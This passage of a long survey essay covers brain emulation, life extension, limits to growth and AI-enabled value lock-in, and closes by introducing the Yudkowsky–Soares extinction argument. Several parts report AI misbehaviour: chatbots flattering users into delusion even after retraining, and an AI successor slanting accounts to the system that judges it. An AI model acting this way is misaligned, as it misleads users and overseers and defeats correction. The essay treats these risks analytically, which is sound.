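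Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, makes the same distinction for AI in general. People who said it would improve very fast were right, but he asks where the promised growth and job losses are. Those effects may only be late. Speech recognition arrived decades late and then spread to a billion phones.

Correcting a new forecast for the errors in old ones can make it worse, because the direction of the error has changed. Good, Moravec and Bell all expected software too soon, but anyone who responded by adding twenty years to every date would have done badly in the 2020s. So would anyone who took Dettmers's warning of a stall in 2025 as a reason to wait. Forecasters who now make all their dates earlier because of Todd's results could predict advances too soon if progress slows.

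None of these records includes a lasting end state that computing was supposed to bring about, because no such forecast has reached its date. Anyone alive to check a forecast of human extinction will find that it was wrong, so a long list of failed ones would exist even if humanity had been very lucky to survive. Events can refute a forecast that a society will never change again or that a person will never die, but no one can ever confirm it.

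## Laboratory and mortality data: computing and immortality

Laboratory results and death records can show whether anyone is getting closer to immortality. Writers use the word for three different things: a lasting record of a person that may answer questions, a running copy of a person's brain, and a body that does not age. Cheap computing is nearly enough to make the record. Copying a brain also requires microscopes and a great deal of biology that nobody yet knows. Computers can only help people look for treatments to stop the body aging.

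### A record that answers questions

In *Digital Immortality* (2001), Bell and Gray describe a range from one-way to two-way immortality. Aristotle and Mozart have the one-way kind, because their work still reaches people. In the two-way kind, part of a person becomes a program that keeps learning and can talk with later generations. Bell and Gray expected this to be possible within the century.

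They were already building an archive called CyberAll, which held about 12 gigabytes of documents, photos, music, lectures and email. They calculated that every conversation a person ever hears would fit in less than a terabyte (a thousand gigabytes), and correctly predicted that a terabyte would cost a few hundred dollars within five to ten years. Their example of a two-way record, an avatar of Einstein that answered viewers' questions, was much weaker because the answers were quotations read out by an actor.

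Steinhart (2007), in *Survival as a Digital Ghost*, imagined a program with two parts: a "diary" that stores everything devices have recorded about a person's life, and an "animator" that tries to infer from those records what being that person was like. In his 2026 version, a wearable device logs the owner's location, heart rate, purchases and speech, and the animator speaks using the owner's face and voice. Steinhart said his dates didn't matter much, but this one was close, since phones and watches now record most of these things and language models can imitate how someone writes and speaks.

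*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which only reproduces a person's output, from an emulation, which must produce the same behaviour through the same internal causes. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary, which learns to write like the author. If a relative asks about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will probably make up something plausible. A true copy of the author's brain would either remember the event or report having no memory of it.

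A fuller record would help only up to a point. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from memory experiments that people retain about a billion bits over a lifetime, or 125 megabytes. A lifetime of recorded speech could be thousands of times larger, but much of what people remember never comes up in conversation. Most people who hope to escape death also want more than a digital ghost. Steinhart counts one as a way of surviving, though he says the same, to a lesser degree, of photographs and diaries.

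### How to copy a brain

Bostrom divides uploading into three steps. The first is to scan the brain. Technicians preserve it, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope. This destroys the brain, so the person must already be dead or die in the process.

The second step is reconstruction. Software lines up the images, follows each neuron from slice to slice and marks the synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. People then correct the software's mistakes, a step called proofreading. The result is a connectome, a diagram of which neurons connect to which.

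In the third step, a computer runs a mathematical model of every neuron and synapse in the diagram. The images show where the synapses are but reveal little about how strongly they act. Silent synapses, for example, look the same as active ones. Researchers therefore also need recordings from living brains to set the numbers in the model and to test it.

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom argued that engineers could do all this without understanding how a brain produces thought. They would need to know only its parts and the rules for how each affects its neighbours. Their argument assumes scale separation, which means that below some level the finer details stop mattering. For example, software can imitate an old computer without simulating the currents in its wires, because only the ones and zeros affect the result. If brains have no such level, whole brain emulation is not feasible.

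### The computing a copy would need

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to run a human brain in real time at different levels of detail. The table's last column uses the earlier estimate that the world's AI chips together equaled about 35 million H100s in December 2026, or 3.5 × 10^22 operations per second.

| What the model includes | Operations per second | Memory, in terabytes | Computing power needed |
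|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 | One AI chip |
| The firing of each neuron | 10^18 | 8,000 | A thousand AI chips |
| The electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 10,000 | 29% of the world's AI chips |
| Chemical concentrations in each part | 10^25 | 1 million | 290 times the world's AI chips |
| Proteins and gene activity | 10^26 | 10 million | 2,900 times |
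| The states of protein complexes | 10^27 | 100 million | 29,000 times |
| The positions of protein complexes | 10^30 | 1 billion | 29 million times |
| Every molecule | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 | 3 × 10^20 times |

The experts at their workshop thought the right level of detail was probably neuron firing, electrical states or chemical concentrations. Even among these three, the computing power needed differs by a factor of ten million. AI Impacts (2015) found published estimates of the brain's computing power from 10^12 to 10^28 operations per second, a gap of 53 doublings. By the lowest estimate, a good graphics card could have run a human mind in about 2008. If a model had to include every molecule and each operation erased one bit, running one brain at room temperature would take at least 300,000 times the power of all the sunlight at the Earth's surface.

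The cost forecasts were just as uncertain. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated that by 2019 a million dollars would buy enough speed to model the firing of every neuron, if supercomputers kept improving at their usual rate. The slower rate of ordinary computers moved the date to 2042. The first date has passed, and a thousand H100s still cost tens of millions of dollars.

A brain simulation needs enough memory as well as speed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain model with fairly simple neurons needs about 10^14 operations per second and one to two terabytes of memory. One Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chip is fast enough but has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so the model would have to be spread over four to seven chips, which must exchange signals quickly.

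Memory is the tighter limit on simulating a human brain at the level of neuron firing. A thousand chips would be fast enough, but holding the 8,000 terabytes of data would take about 28,000 Blackwell Ultras. At the more detailed electrical level, speed is the tighter limit, because about 35,000 chips could hold the data but the calculations would need ten million H100s.

### What a copied fly brain can do

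The best test so far comes from the fruit fly. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps 139,255 neurons in an adult female and 54.5 million synapses between them. Software traced the neurons in existing microscope images. Fly researchers around the world, teams at Princeton and Cambridge, and volunteers corrected the tracing.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned a version of this map with 127,400 neurons into a working model. Each neuron has a voltage v and an incoming signal g, which follow two equations:

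dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀))/T

dg/dt = −g/τ

V₀ is the resting voltage, −52 millivolts. Without input, v drifts back to V₀ over about T = 20 milliseconds, and g fades over τ = 5 milliseconds. A neuron fires when v reaches −45 millivolts, then resets to −52. When it fires, it adds 0.275 millivolts to g in the next neuron for every synapse between them, or subtracts that amount if it is inhibitory. By these equations, about 160 excitatory synapses must deliver a signal at the same instant to make a resting neuron fire. The 0.275 was the only number Shiu and colleagues were free to adjust, and they took everything else from the map or earlier research.

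They then switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and watched a motor neuron that helps a real fly extend its feeding tube. The motor neuron fired in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one run out of 100, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

Researchers also tested 164 of the model's predictions on living flies by switching on neurons with light, and 91% were right. This is less impressive than it sounds, because 106 of the predictions came from a single experiment on whether switching on a type of neuron would make the fly extend its feeding tube. Only 14 types did, so always answering "no" would have been right 87% of the time, compared with 95% for the model. On the other predictions, the model was right 84% of the time. Some of these were discoveries. For example, researchers had thought that one group of taste neurons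 attracted flies to low levels of salt, but the model predicted that these neurons would discourage feeding, and in live flies they did.

The model's errors also help identify what it lacks. Every neuron in the model is silent until something stimulates it, so an inhibitory neuron often has nothing to inhibit. The model also leaves out hunger, hormones and most of the chemicals that change how neurons behave. One neuron type that the model got wrong appears to rely on such a chemical.

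In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to clean itself, and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the company connected Shiu's brain model to an existing model of a fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, the brain model receives signals from the virtual senses and sends commands to the body. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain, but Eon uses only a handful. The company manually set how strongly these neurons affect movement. Separate software, trained to imitate real flies, moves the legs. The virtual fly's vision has little effect on its behavior.

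Two weeks later the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues released a counterexample, which The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes. They connected the same kind of fly body to the connectome of a roundworm, which has about 300 neurons and no legs. After training, the worm's brain could make the fly's body walk. So realistic walking is no evidence that a program has copied a fly. Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, agreed that the virtual fly was not a full copy. His 2024 shuffling experiment is better evidence, because it shows that a wrongly wired brain fails the test.

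A map of a fly's brain and nerve cord, the counterpart of a spinal cord, suggests that even a perfect copy of the brain would leave out much of what controls the body. The map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, also links the brain and cord to the muscles and organs. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, the neurons that control a body part get their strongest signals from the senses in that same part, while the thinking regions of the brain connect only weakly to them. If people are built similarly, an uploaded brain would also need a good model of its nerves and body.

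### From a cubic millimetre to a human brain

In 1979 Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, said it was useless to ask for things like the wiring and activity of every neuron in a cubic millimetre of brain. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, came close to getting this. They recorded about 76,000 neurons in a mouse while it watched videos, then removed that piece of its brain and cut it into almost 28,000 slices over 12 days, with people on watch around the clock. Five automated microscopes then took six months to photograph the slices, producing two petabytes (2,000 terabytes) of images. Software found more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, but people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons.

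*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes an AI model trained on these recordings that can predict how the mouse's neurons respond to videos. It is a simulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' sense, because it learned from the neurons' activity and does not use their wiring.

A cubic millimetre is about 0.2% of a mouse brain and less than a millionth of a human one. The same five microscopes would take about 250 years to image a whole mouse brain and 700,000 years to image a human brain. The images of the human brain would take up nearly three zettabytes, or three billion terabytes.

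The full cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first roundworm map, published in 1986, to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. At $100 each, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The cost has halved about every five years, and at that rate the total would take another 70 years to fall to a billion dollars. Human neurons are also larger and harder to trace than those of a fish larva. But AI has recently cut some tracing errors by a factor of ten or more, and a method that swells the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can show the synapses may be much cheaper than using electron microscopes.

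### What holds emulation back

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought that the most likely obstacles to brain emulation were computing power and money for large scanning facilities. Experience with small animals suggests that gaps in biological knowledge are a more likely obstacle. Researchers have had a wiring diagram of the roundworm's nervous system for 40 years, and its 300 neurons have long been easy to simulate, but the best models reproduce only some of the worm's behaviour.

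A map of a brain's wiring leaves too many numbers unknown, and recordings don't yet supply them. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers can record about half of a roundworm's neurons at once, 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain, and 1% of a mouse's. They expect that recording every neuron in a living mammal will remain extremely difficult. They plan to learn in small animals how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its behaviour, then apply those rules to scans of larger brains. They estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so more money and staff could speed up the work considerably.

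The fly model's most serious gap, for anyone who wants to live as an upload, is learning. Brains store long-term memories by changing their synapses, but the model's synapses never change. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that a human emulation with fixed synapses would be severely confused and unable to form new memories.

For a mouse or a person, scanning is the first obstacle and gaps in biological knowledge are the second. Computing comes third if simulating neuron firing or electrical states is enough. If an emulation has to include chemical concentrations, computing becomes a major obstacle, because one person would need hundreds of times the power of all present AI chips. It is hard to predict uploading from the growth of computing power, since nobody knows which level of detail in the table an emulation would need.

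### Whether the copy would be the same person

Suppose the copy works and remembers the original's childhood. Some philosophers would say the person has survived, because a person is a pattern of memories and character that can move from one body to another. Others think a person is a particular living body or brain. In their view, the original died during the scan and the copy is someone new with the same memories.

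The usual objection to the pattern view is that a computer could run two copies of a person at once. The copies would lead different lives, so they can't both be the original person, and neither is a better candidate than the other. The philosopher Derek Parfit replied that identity is not what matters. If somebody continues a person's memories, plans and character, that may be as good as survival, even if two people do.

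No experiment can settle whether a person would survive as an emulation of their brain, because a faithful copy would sincerely say that it had survived whether or not that was true. Whole brain emulation could therefore succeed completely as engineering while people still disagreed about whether it had saved anyone's life.

### What the death records show

Keeping the original body alive avoids this dispute. Life expectancy at birth in rich countries rose by about 30 years during the twentieth century, or 0.3 years per year. In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*, Olshansky, Willcox and colleagues (2024) asked whether this could continue. They used official death statistics from 1990 to 2019 for Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, including Japan, Switzerland and South Korea. From these they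 calculated how many people survive to each age and how widely ages at death vary.

Life expectancy was still rising, but more slowly. Ages at death had also moved closer together, while the maximum lifespan had not changed, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024). Olshansky and colleagues concluded that at most 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100, unless medicine can markedly slow ageing itself. Olshansky told TIME (2024) that he and his colleagues had predicted the slowdown in 1990.

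*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (2026) is more hopeful. In the 1960s, after medicine had nearly eliminated infectious diseases in rich countries, many people thought it had little left to gain. Then better prevention and treatment of heart disease brought large improvements. New treatments for cancer or dementia might do the same, and lifespans have repeatedly passed limits that experts proposed. These are good reasons to expect progress to return to its old pace, but not to greatly exceed it.

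Kurzweil expects life expectancy to rise much faster. He has predicted that by the early 2030s medicine will add at least a year to it every year, more than three times the average pace of the twentieth century. People in the field call this escape velocity, a term de Grey (2004) applied to ageing in *Escape Velocity*.

An adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years. If medicine halved the risk at every age, an 80-year-old would have the risk that a 72-year-old has now, and life expectancy would rise by about eight years. For life expectancy to rise by a year every year, medicine would have to reduce the risk at every age by about 8% annually, indefinitely.

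Even that would not make anyone young, because medical progress would only cancel the effect of growing older. Each person's yearly risk of dying would stay where it was when the process began. A 60-year-old with a 1% risk would live another 100 years on average, but an 80-year-old with a 5% risk would live only another 20. Old people would need treatments that reverse ageing to live longer than that.

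### A new kind of treatment

Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* objects that past death rates reflect attempts to treat the diseases of old age one at a time. Researchers are now trying to treat ageing itself, so old trends may be a poor guide. This is a fair point, and Olshansky and colleagues make an exception for treatments that slow ageing. Death records can't show whether such treatments will work, and the Fight Aging! article concedes that none has yet reached ordinary medical practice on any scale.

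Most of the encouraging evidence comes from animals. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* (2025) reports that switching off a single gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan. Other researchers try to clear out worn-out cells that harm their neighbours, or to reprogram old cells into a younger state. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* (2025), co-written by a specialist in cancer cells, expresses doubt that anyone can do this throughout a human body without serious side effects. Cells reprogrammed too far can form tumours. The longest-lived person on record is still Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122.

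AI has started to produce drugs for diseases of old age. Insilico Medicine used it to choose the target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a lung-scarring disease that mostly affects older people. In a trial published in 2025, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The trial had only 71 patients in four groups, and a drug for one lung disease does not slow ageing in general.

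Computers can design such drugs quickly, but researchers still have to wait to see whether people who take them live longer. If a treatment cut the death rate among 65-year-olds by a quarter, from about 1.5% a year, researchers would need to follow roughly 6,000 people for five years to detect the effect by the usual statistical standards. A treatment with a bigger effect would need a smaller trial. Blood tests that reliably measured ageing could shorten the wait, but researchers would first have to show that the tests predict how long people live.

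### Accidents after the end of ageing

Even if ageing were stopped completely, people could still die in accidents. Bostrom estimates that someone who kept the death rate of a 20-year-old, roughly one in a thousand per year, would live about a thousand years. If the yearly risk stays at m, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−mt) and the average lifespan is 1/m. At Bostrom's rate, half of people would be dead after 693 years, and only one in 22,000 would reach the age of 10,000. If all 8.3 billion people alive today stopped ageing at 20, the last of them would die in about 23,000 years, long before reaching any limit set by physics.

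These lives would lengthen in proportion to any fall in risk, so a tenth of the risk would mean ten times the lifespan. But a person has a chance of living for ever only if their risk keeps falling, and falls fast enough. If it started at one in a thousand a year and halved every century, the person would have an 87% chance of never dying. If it fell only in inverse proportion to the person's age, they would still be certain to die eventually.

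Uploads could do better by keeping backups. Suppose an upload has three copies in different places, each with a 1% chance of being lost in any year, and replaces lost copies at the end of the year. It would lose all three in the same year only about once in a million years. This assumes the losses are independent, but a war, a software fault or the bankruptcy of the company that runs the computers could destroy every copy at once. If the chance of that is one in a thousand each year, the upload can expect to live about a thousand years, the same as Bostrom's ageless 20-year-old.

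## Argument and models: could a world rich in computing stop changing?

Stasis can mean that economic growth ends, that institutions or values become fixed, or that people's experiences repeat. Any of these could happen without the others. Economies barely grew for most of history, yet kingdoms and religions rose and fell. Bostrom quotes the economist Robert Heilbroner, who noted that people in the first great states wrote of triumph and ruin but never expected material conditions to change. Conversely, a dictatorship could last for ever while its economy spread through the galaxy.

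### Why growth has to end

Holden Karnofsky (2021), in *This Can't Go On*, worked out how long an economy could keep growing by 2% a year, roughly the recent rate in the United States. It would double every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be 1.02^8200, or about 3 × 10^70, times its present size. The Milky Way has at most about 5.4 × 10^69 atoms, assuming all its mass is hydrogen, the lightest element, so each atom would have to support about six economies the size of today's world economy. Other galaxies are too far away to reach in that time, even at the speed of light.

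The result hardly depends on the details. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes an earlier version by the economist Robin Hanson, who put the number of atoms in the solar system at about 10^57. An economy confined to the solar system would reach the limit of one present-day world economy per atom only about 1,500 years sooner than one with the whole galaxy. For the galaxy, growth of 1% a year instead of 2% would extend the time to about 16,000 years. Many people expect AI to make growth faster, and an economy that doubled every year would hit the limit within 250 years, while one that doubled every month would hit it within 20.

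Some of Karnofsky's readers objected that growth need not use more matter, because creative people could keep making life better with the same resources. He replied in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. No law of physics stops measured economic output from rising, but for it to reach that level with the same population, each second of a person's life would have to be worth as much as 10^63 years at today's average income. Karnofsky grants that some technology might support several of today's civilisations per atom, but only by transforming human life far more than all of history has. So anything measured in atoms, energy or operations must stop growing, and value almost certainly must too.

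The calculation gives a ceiling about 234 doublings above the present economy, but it doesn't show where below that ceiling growth will stop. A halt after ten more doublings, with the economy a thousand times larger, fits the calculation as well as a halt after 200. Karnofsky himself doesn't think a gradual slowdown is the most likely future. He cites David Roodman of Open Philanthropy, who fitted a curve to the economic growth of past millennia and found that it reaches infinity this century. The curve is weak support because von Foerster's similar curve for population failed.

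### Bostrom's case against a plateau

Bostrom finds an immediate plateau in technology implausible because it would have to begin during the fastest change in recorded history. If the world economy kept growing at the rate of the previous half-century, it would be seven times larger by 2050 and almost 50 times larger by 2100. He also lists foreseeable technologies, such as drugs that safely adjust mood and personality, and asks anyone who doubts they will be developed whether they will still be missing in 200 or 10,000 years.

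A later halt needs a cause, and Bostrom considers three. One is that the laws of physics might forbid anything much beyond the present human condition, but the known laws seem to allow far longer lives and far more capable minds, and they leave room for much more computing.

The next possibility is that the technology is too difficult. Bostrom replies that if each step is feasible, having many steps only causes delay. Progress would stop permanently only if the necessary machines were so complex and so intolerant of errors that nobody could build them by trial and error or test their parts separately. Some systems may be like that. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that safety measures can make a complex system more dangerous, and Bostrom gives the example of extra guards, any of whom might be working for the attackers. But the barrier would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology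 and AI, since any one of them might be enough.

His reply leaves out how much research each discovery takes. Suppose every discovery takes ten times as much research as the one before, and the research budget has stopped growing because the economy has. If the first discovery takes a year, the tenth takes a billion years. Every discovery is feasible, yet technology would seem to have stopped changing to anyone alive at the time. But for this to produce a plateau near the present, the research needed per discovery would have to start rising that steeply very soon and in every important field. The recent acceleration of AI research is evidence against that.

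Finally, humanity might decide to stop developing technology. Bostrom thinks this would require enough people to turn against it, every country and underground group to comply, and the ban to survive for tens of thousands of years. The ban would also have to work without methods that themselves transform human life, such as mind control or total surveillance by a government, because he suspects that the result would no longer be the human condition.

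### How machines could preserve a constitution

By contrast, "AGI and Lock-in", by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that advanced AI could preserve chosen goals for an extremely long time. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) illustrates the argument with a single power that rules the world and wants to keep a constitution for ever. This power trains an AI system to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, puts the system in charge of the police and the army, and stores copies of it in many places. As the working system learns and changes, the rulers can start up the original and ask whether its successor is still faithful to the constitution. Forethought compares this to consulting the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of the Supreme Court.

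Storing the system without errors is the easy part. Suppose it consists of 10^13 bits, stored so unreliably that each bit in each copy has a one in a thousand chance of flipping every year. Once a year, a machine compares all the copies and resets each bit to the majority value. With 19 copies, the chance that even one bit ends up wrong within a billion years is below one in a thousand. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so it doesn't cover a fault in the comparing machine or an operator who wants to change the goals.

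The other parts are harder. Developers can't yet reliably give an AI system a chosen goal, and a constitution may be unclear about situations its authors never imagined. After a million years, the original system would also need somebody to explain the world to it. If the only guide is the successor it is supposed to judge, the successor could slant the account.

Forethought adds several other ways to stop values from changing. Rulers could live indefinitely or copy themselves. If Stalin could have uploaded his mind, every member of the Politburo and every police officer could have been a copy of him. People could also design their successors. Forethought cites the physicist Max Planck's view that new scientific ideas win mainly because their opponents die. If moral progress works the same way, a generation that chose its descendants' opinions would end it, even without a dictator. A regime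 whose citizens were designed to support it wouldn't need to watch them. Individuals could also lock in their own beliefs, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of a religious believer who makes it much harder for themselves to lose their faith and does the same to their children.

In this literature, lock-in is broader than stasis. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman count a feature of the world as locked in once uncertainty about how it will turn out has fallen sharply, even if it keeps changing. Examples would include a world that could only alternate between boom and bust, or a victory by the United States or China that shaped everything afterwards without stopping change. Forethought expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future will be, but that figure includes lock-in without stasis, so it isn't an estimate of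 the chance of stasis.

### Where the two cases conflict

Bostrom's view is mostly compatible with that of the lock-in theorists. He argues that technology and the human condition won't stay near their present level, while they argue that values or institutions could stay fixed in a world with far better technology. A galaxy of uploaded citizens under an unchangeable constitution would fit both views, since Bostrom would call it posthuman. He also accepts that one aspect of life may stop changing while others continue to, and cites as an example Francis Fukuyama's claim that liberal democracy is the final form of government.

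Bostrom treats permanence as a serious obstacle to a decision to stop, while Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe machines that might overcome it. Such machines could enforce a ban on new technology as easily as any other law. People might then farm, marry and die at 80 for a million years, guarded by machines far more intelligent than they were. By the usual measures of human life, that is a plateau. Bostrom's point about enforcement still applies, because a species that has permanently lost control of its future is in a new condition, even if its daily life is familiar. The remaining disagreement is partly about the word "posthuman". On the practical question, Bostrom concedes that a very stable political system, supported by surveillance and population control, could help a plateau last.

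Clarke's Diaspar fits this reading well, since its founders had to redesign human nature to keep their city the same.

### How long could a regime last?

Attempts to make beliefs permanent are common, and so far all of them have failed or are too recent to judge. Forethought gives the example of the crusade that Pope Innocent III began in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350, but the Reformation still began in 1517. Forethought replies that past rulers died, could not choose their successors' values and could not foresee new inventions. Unpredictable change can also end in a stable state, as when a roulette ball settles.

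It adds that a regime need not start with permanent control. A government that is secure for ten years might use that time to become secure for another 20, and then for another 40. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the government has a 5% chance of losing power in each of these lengthening periods, it has about a 60% chance of surviving the first ten, which last 10,230 years in total, and a 25% chance of lasting a billion years. If the periods stayed at ten years, its chance of reaching 10,000 years would be less than one in 10^22.

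Such a regime would still fall eventually unless the risk per period shrank too. If the risk halved each period, the regime would have about a 90% chance of lasting forever, leaving aside the limits set by physics. But nobody has shown that rulers can keep halving the risk.

In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the less developed parts of his own argument. He thinks technology could remove most of what has disrupted past regimes, including death, the replacement of one generation by the next, natural disasters and governments' inability to monitor their subjects. It might not remove competition. A government with complete control at home can still be attacked by another, so it may have to keep changing to survive.

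Karnofsky suggests three ways competition might end. The first country to automate research could gain the equivalent of a several-century lead within months. The great powers could divide up the galaxy by treaty. Or settlements in space could turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack, in which case whoever arrived first might keep them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that AI might let a country commit itself irrevocably to retaliating after an attack, even if doing so harmed the country itself. This could deter attackers, though a false alarm would then be disastrous.

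Hanson raises a different objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review on his blog, Overcoming Bias, of a book by the philosopher William MacAskill. He argues that MacAskill mixes up two very different processes. In one, an immortal power takes over the world and forbids any departure from its values. In the other, competition determines which values win. As Karnofsky describes Hanson's view, a population that grew until it could barely support itself would consist almost entirely of beings that work all the time. Its values would be fixed without a ruler, and overthrowing a government would not change them.

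Karnofsky also argues that lock-in becomes more likely the longer history goes on, because an open society can choose it at any time, but a locked-in society may never be able to reverse the choice. This argument depends on lock-ins being permanent. If they broke down at the same rate as they formed, societies would be open about half the time in the long run.

### Models of lock-in without a dictator

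Two recent papers model a milder process, in which AI systems learn people's views and repeat them back. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models one AI adviser and a group of people who are all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Everyone makes noisy measurements. The AI combines their opinions and tells them the result, which they treat as independent evidence even though it includes their own earlier opinions. They therefore count the same evidence twice, then report their inflated confidence to the AI.

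If there are N − 1 people, the AI gives each person's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's opinion a weight of λ₂, the outcome depends on

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

Confidence grows by this factor on each round trip. If the factor is below 1, the echo fades and everyone eventually finds the true value. If it is above 1, confidence grows exponentially while real evidence arrives at a steady rate, so early errors outweigh later evidence and the group settles on a wrong answer. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause this.

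A system with a billion users may not cross the threshold as easily as it seems, because the weights would probably shrink as the group grew. If the AI averaged its users' opinions, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and the factor would exceed 1 only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. The mistake is also reversible in the model, since new evidence would eventually correct people if they later trusted the AI less and the factor fell below 1.

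Qiu and colleagues also had 100 copies of a small language model talk with an AI "authority" about opinions taken from Reddit. The copies started in two camps on the legacy of the US judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, but nearly all agreed after 200 rounds. Copies of one model may agree more readily than people do. Real conversations with ChatGPT give partial support, since the range of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after some new versions came out and stayed lower. In some cases, though, the range grew over time.

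Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, give each person a personal assistant instead. In the simplest version, V stands for the person's values, M for the assistant's record of them, and E for the values that best suit current conditions:

dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

The assistant pulls the person towards its record with strength α, and experience pulls the person towards E with strength w. The assistant updates its record at rate λ. If conditions change at a steady speed v, the person's values end up behind by

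(v/w)(1 + α/λ)

Without the assistant, the gap is v/w. With the paper's standard settings, where α and λ are both 0.1, it is 2v/w. Raising the pull to 0.5 increases the gap to 6v/w, and updating the record five times as fast then brings it back to 2v/w. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt as their users change, and within the model this clearly helps.

These equations produce a delay, although the danger is described as value lock-in. Once the gap between people's values and their conditions has settled, values change exactly as fast as conditions do. In one simulation, people with strongly influential assistants appear to be trapped after a sudden large shock, but the run ends 120 steps later. With the standard settings for everything else, the equations imply that these people would close 90% of the gap after about 290 steps, compared with about 45 for people without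 assistants. They would always recover eventually, as long as they learned something from experience.

A long delay could still do great harm, for example if an old norm prevented a quick response to a disaster. People might also keep using an outdated assistant. In the model, they stop only when it disagrees with them, so they may keep trusting one that shares their mistakes, and flattery makes this worse. But the model needs some further mechanism to turn slow change into permanent stasis. It also assumes that the best values are whatever suits current conditions, so it cannot represent someone who is right to resist those conditions.

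### When experience has to repeat

Bostrom notes that a closed system with finitely many states must settle into one state or a cycle. Suppose it has W possible states and a fixed rule that determines each next state from the present one. After W steps it must have returned to an earlier state, because it has run out of new ones. It then repeats the same path for ever. If the rule is also reversible, no two states can lead to the same next state, so the system must return to its starting state. A system with random steps would also revisit old states, but not always in the same order.

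A mind with N bits of memory has 2^N states, so each extra bit doubles the time before it must repeat a state. Landauer estimated that a person remembers about a billion bits over a lifetime, which gives about 10^301,000,000 states. At 10^15 steps per second, the mind could run without repeating a state for about 10^301,000,000 seconds, because dividing by 10^15 takes only 15 off the exponent. The universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

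That is the longest possible wait before a state repeats. A rule chosen at random would usually produce a repeat sooner, after a number of steps roughly equal to the square root of the number of states, for the same reason that shared birthdays are common in small groups. That is still about 10^150,000,000 steps.

Energy would run out much sooner. Krauss and Starkman calculated that about 2^399 bits could be processed in the whole future of the universe. If each step erased one bit, that would not be enough to take a 400-bit (50-byte) memory through all its states. Anything we would call a mind would have more memory than that, so it would run out of energy before it was forced to repeat a state, unless it used reversible computing.

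States that differ by one bit might feel the same, so experience could repeat long before the state of the memory did. Bostrom makes a similar point about systems with infinitely many states but only finitely many that anyone could tell apart. Still, there are a great many distinguishable experiences. A person who retains a billion bits over 25,000 days retains 40,000 bits a day, enough for about 10^12,000 days that differ in what the person remembers. Most of those memories would be meaningless noise, and nobody knows how many would be of a day worth living.

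A mind can also repeat itself by choice or habit while nearly all its possible states remain unused. Vinge's tape loop and Williams's bored card players are about this kind of repetition, which depends on psychology. Adding memory would postpone the mathematical limit but might not help someone who had lost interest in anything new.

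## Surveys and observed incidents: computing and catastrophe

The best-known argument that advanced AI will cause human extinction is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. Applied to computing, it has three steps:

1. More computing power, together with better methods, yields systems far abler than people.
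2. The aims of these systems may differ from what people want.
3. If the gap in ability is large enough, people cannot correct the result.

### From ability to extinction

The second step depends on how companies make AI. Engineers who build a television understand its parts, but a language model is more like something grown. Training adjusts a huge collection of numbers until the model does well, and nobody knows in much detail how those numbers produce its behaviour. *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, an article from Vox, gives the example of some chatbots that agreed with their users so readily that the users became delusional. No developer had wanted this, and the flattery continued after companies tried to train it away.

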